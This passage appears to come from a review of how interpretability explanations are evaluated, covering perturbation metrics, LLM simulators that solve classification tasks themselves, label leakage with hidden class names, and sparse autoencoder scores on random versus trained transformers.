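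The search did best on one score and came close to the best on another. Occlusion's 1.00 is automatic because that score compares a method's ratings with the quantity occlusion calculates. On the last score, random rankings beat every real method, and Zhou and Shah conclude that the score is flawed. The results show little sign that the search overfitted badly, but all these scores are based on changing words and watching the output. If that idea is wrong, they could all be misleading in the same way.

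Zhou and Shah ran a stronger test on classifiers whose reasoning was largely known. They gave the training reviews random labels, then inserted a giveaway sentence such as "This is a great movie!" into some of them, so the classifier could do well only by relying on the giveaway. When only one label had giveaway sentences, the top-ranked words from the search included 92% of the inserted words, compared with 84% for LIME. When both labels had them, the figures were 67% and 72%. As with a held-out test, an explanation method can't optimize for this test directly, because it has no access to the list of inserted words.

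The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and Shah search for a better explanation of a fixed classifier, while Hsia and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and change the classifier. Zhou and Shah's search can be useful when nobody has designed the classifier to score well, but on one of Hsia and colleagues' altered models it would probably find the words whose absence triggers the detector. So comprehensiveness and sufficiency are safer for comparing explanations of one model than for deciding which of several models is easier to explain.

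Zhou and Shah's main experiments used one sentiment classifier, and they didn't test whether people understood it better with the explanations found by search. They recommend judging explanations by demonstrable utility, meaning a measurable improvement in a practical task such as finding out whether a classifier relies on irrelevant features.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Simulatability requires the reader to predict what the model will do, so it might seem harder to game. Poché and colleagues tested an automated version in which a language model receives explanations of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's labels for new texts.

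They used classifiers for six datasets, including short biographies labelled by profession and movie reviews labelled by sentiment. In the fullest setup, the simulator saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and some explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 more. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A simulator that always gave each text's correct label should therefore score about 0.5.

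Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The prompt contained no information about these mistakes, so the simulator must have made the same ones when classifying the texts itself. Some texts may be ambiguous or mislabelled in ways that mislead both models.

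The results for IMDB, one of the movie review datasets, show more directly that simulators were solving the task themselves, when the score was supposed to measure how well they could predict the classifier. Given only the task description, every simulator identified the true sentiment of more than 90% of reviews, but none matched the classifier on more than 53% with any kind of prompt.

Poché and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: highlighted words, written justifications, and concepts, which are groups of words that represent patterns inside the classifier. With three of the four simulators, concepts usually raised scores by only one to three percentage points, and the other explanations helped less or not at all. With the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, explanations lowered the score.

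The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to its score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers even when it disagreed with them generally lowered the scores.

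These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to distinguish similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Scores without explanations were also lower there, which left more room for improvement.

### Hidden class names and label leakage

One way to stop a simulator from solving the task is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then has to learn what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. But this creates another shortcut, label leakage, in which an explanation raises the score by revealing which class each label stands for.

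To test for leakage, Poché and colleagues added a mock explanation method whose only concepts are the names of the classes. If the classifier predicts "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". When the class names were visible, the mock method scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. When they were hidden, it beat every real concept method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

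The mock explanation gives the simulator useful information, because nobody can predict "Class_0" without knowing what it means, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one profession over another. The best real method was about 0.116 better than no explanation, and some of that gain may also come from leakage, since a concept such as "teeth" makes it easy to guess which label means "dentist". Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't stop this leakage, because synonyms and related words reveal them too.

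Poché and colleagues recommend including a mock method like this one in every test with hidden names. A real explanation should have to beat it. They also recommend tests with

- more texts that the classifier gets wrong,
- new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve itself,
- several simulators, with separate results for each and a preference for more capable ones, and
- enough repetitions for stable estimates, along with the size and statistical significance of each effect.

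Including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test set reduces how much a simulator can gain by solving the task itself. If the classifier is wrong on 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores only 0.2. More capable simulators might also follow explanations better, since the ones in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step. But they would also be better at solving the task, so the no-explanation baseline would still be necessary.

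### Describing the units of a random network

Explanations can also describe a network's internal units. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the activations in more meaningful units, called latents:

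activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed direction, each z is the strength of one latent, and training keeps most z values at zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept the transformer has learned.

Researchers usually check this with an automated interpretability score like the one *Sparse Transformer* used for neurons. One language model describes a latent from examples, then that model or another uses the description to predict when the latent is active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions.

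Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what happens when the transformer hasn't learned anything. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model at the very start of training
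- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its initial list of numbers
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random numbers every time a token appears.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each latent. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and predicted whether the latent was active on them. The measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

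The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, which was near 0.5. Heap and colleagues plot the averages without giving exact numbers, but they publish scores for some individual latents. In the largest trained model, eight latents from the earlier layers averaged 0.92, and four from the last two layers examined averaged 0.71. Four control latents averaged 0.51. These samples are too small for precise comparisons.

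The score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. For one model, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders with far fewer latents. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations much less accurately but got about the same interpretability scores.

### Why random units can be easy to describe

A unit can be easy to describe even if its weights are random. Suppose a hidden unit computes relu(0.7x₁ − 0.9x₂ − 0.3x₃) on the three votes. It is active exactly when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. A reader given this description can predict whether the unit is active for all eight inputs, so the unit gets a perfect score even though it has nothing to do with a majority vote.

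In a random transformer, a given token always starts as the same vector, so its activations remain somewhat similar wherever it appears, and a latent can respond to one particular word. The control gives the token a new vector each time, which breaks this link and explains the control's low score. Heap and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. If the activations are a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse values z, so an autoencoder may still find those values. They leave open how much of the result this explains.

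The examples support this account. Latents in the random models responded to single words such as "papers", "small" and "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

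A description can also score well when it is partly wrong. One latent in the trained model scored 0.961 with a description about words starting with "Re" that indicate "repetition, return, or renewal", but all five published examples are names beginning with "Kre", such as Kreikas and Kreber. The description probably scored well because it mentioned the right letters, which helped locate the latent's activity. The stated meaning was wrong, and the description didn't show what the latent contributed to the model's predictions.

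### Replies and stricter baselines

Several replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that the result reflected a problem with the score, not with sparse autoencoders. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so a high average score may mostly reflect them. Another quoted a 2023 check by Anthropic, whose researchers had also trained an autoencoder on a model with random weights. They found many single-token features but couldn't sensibly interpret the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

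Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say autoencoders may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that their result concerns only what a high average score can prove. Their data on token spread support both sides, showing a difference between the trained and random models that was not reflected in the interpretability score.

The thread's title compares the result to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and found apparent brain responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends to many other ways of explaining networks, and that researchers should test their findings against randomized versions of the same network, since a result can be far better than chance and still no better than what a random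 network gives.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the transformer. In one version, they kept each direction d close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the two. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. When latents were used to change specific facts in the model's answers, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained one.

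But these directions weren't completely random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, and training could freely adjust when each latent became active. Stricter versions did worse on some measures. The fact-editing score fell to about 0.6 when the directions were completely fixed, and only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7 when random weights determined which texts activated each latent. So the scores respond to training, but much less than one would expect if they measured what the autoencoder had learned.

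Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, to check how many of them an autoencoder would recover. In the more realistic of two setups, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

*Sparse Transformer* reports a score of 0.866 for its sparse network and 0.667 for a dense trained network of the same width, which suggests that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Scoring the same sparse network with random weights would show how much of the 0.866 depends on what the network has learned.
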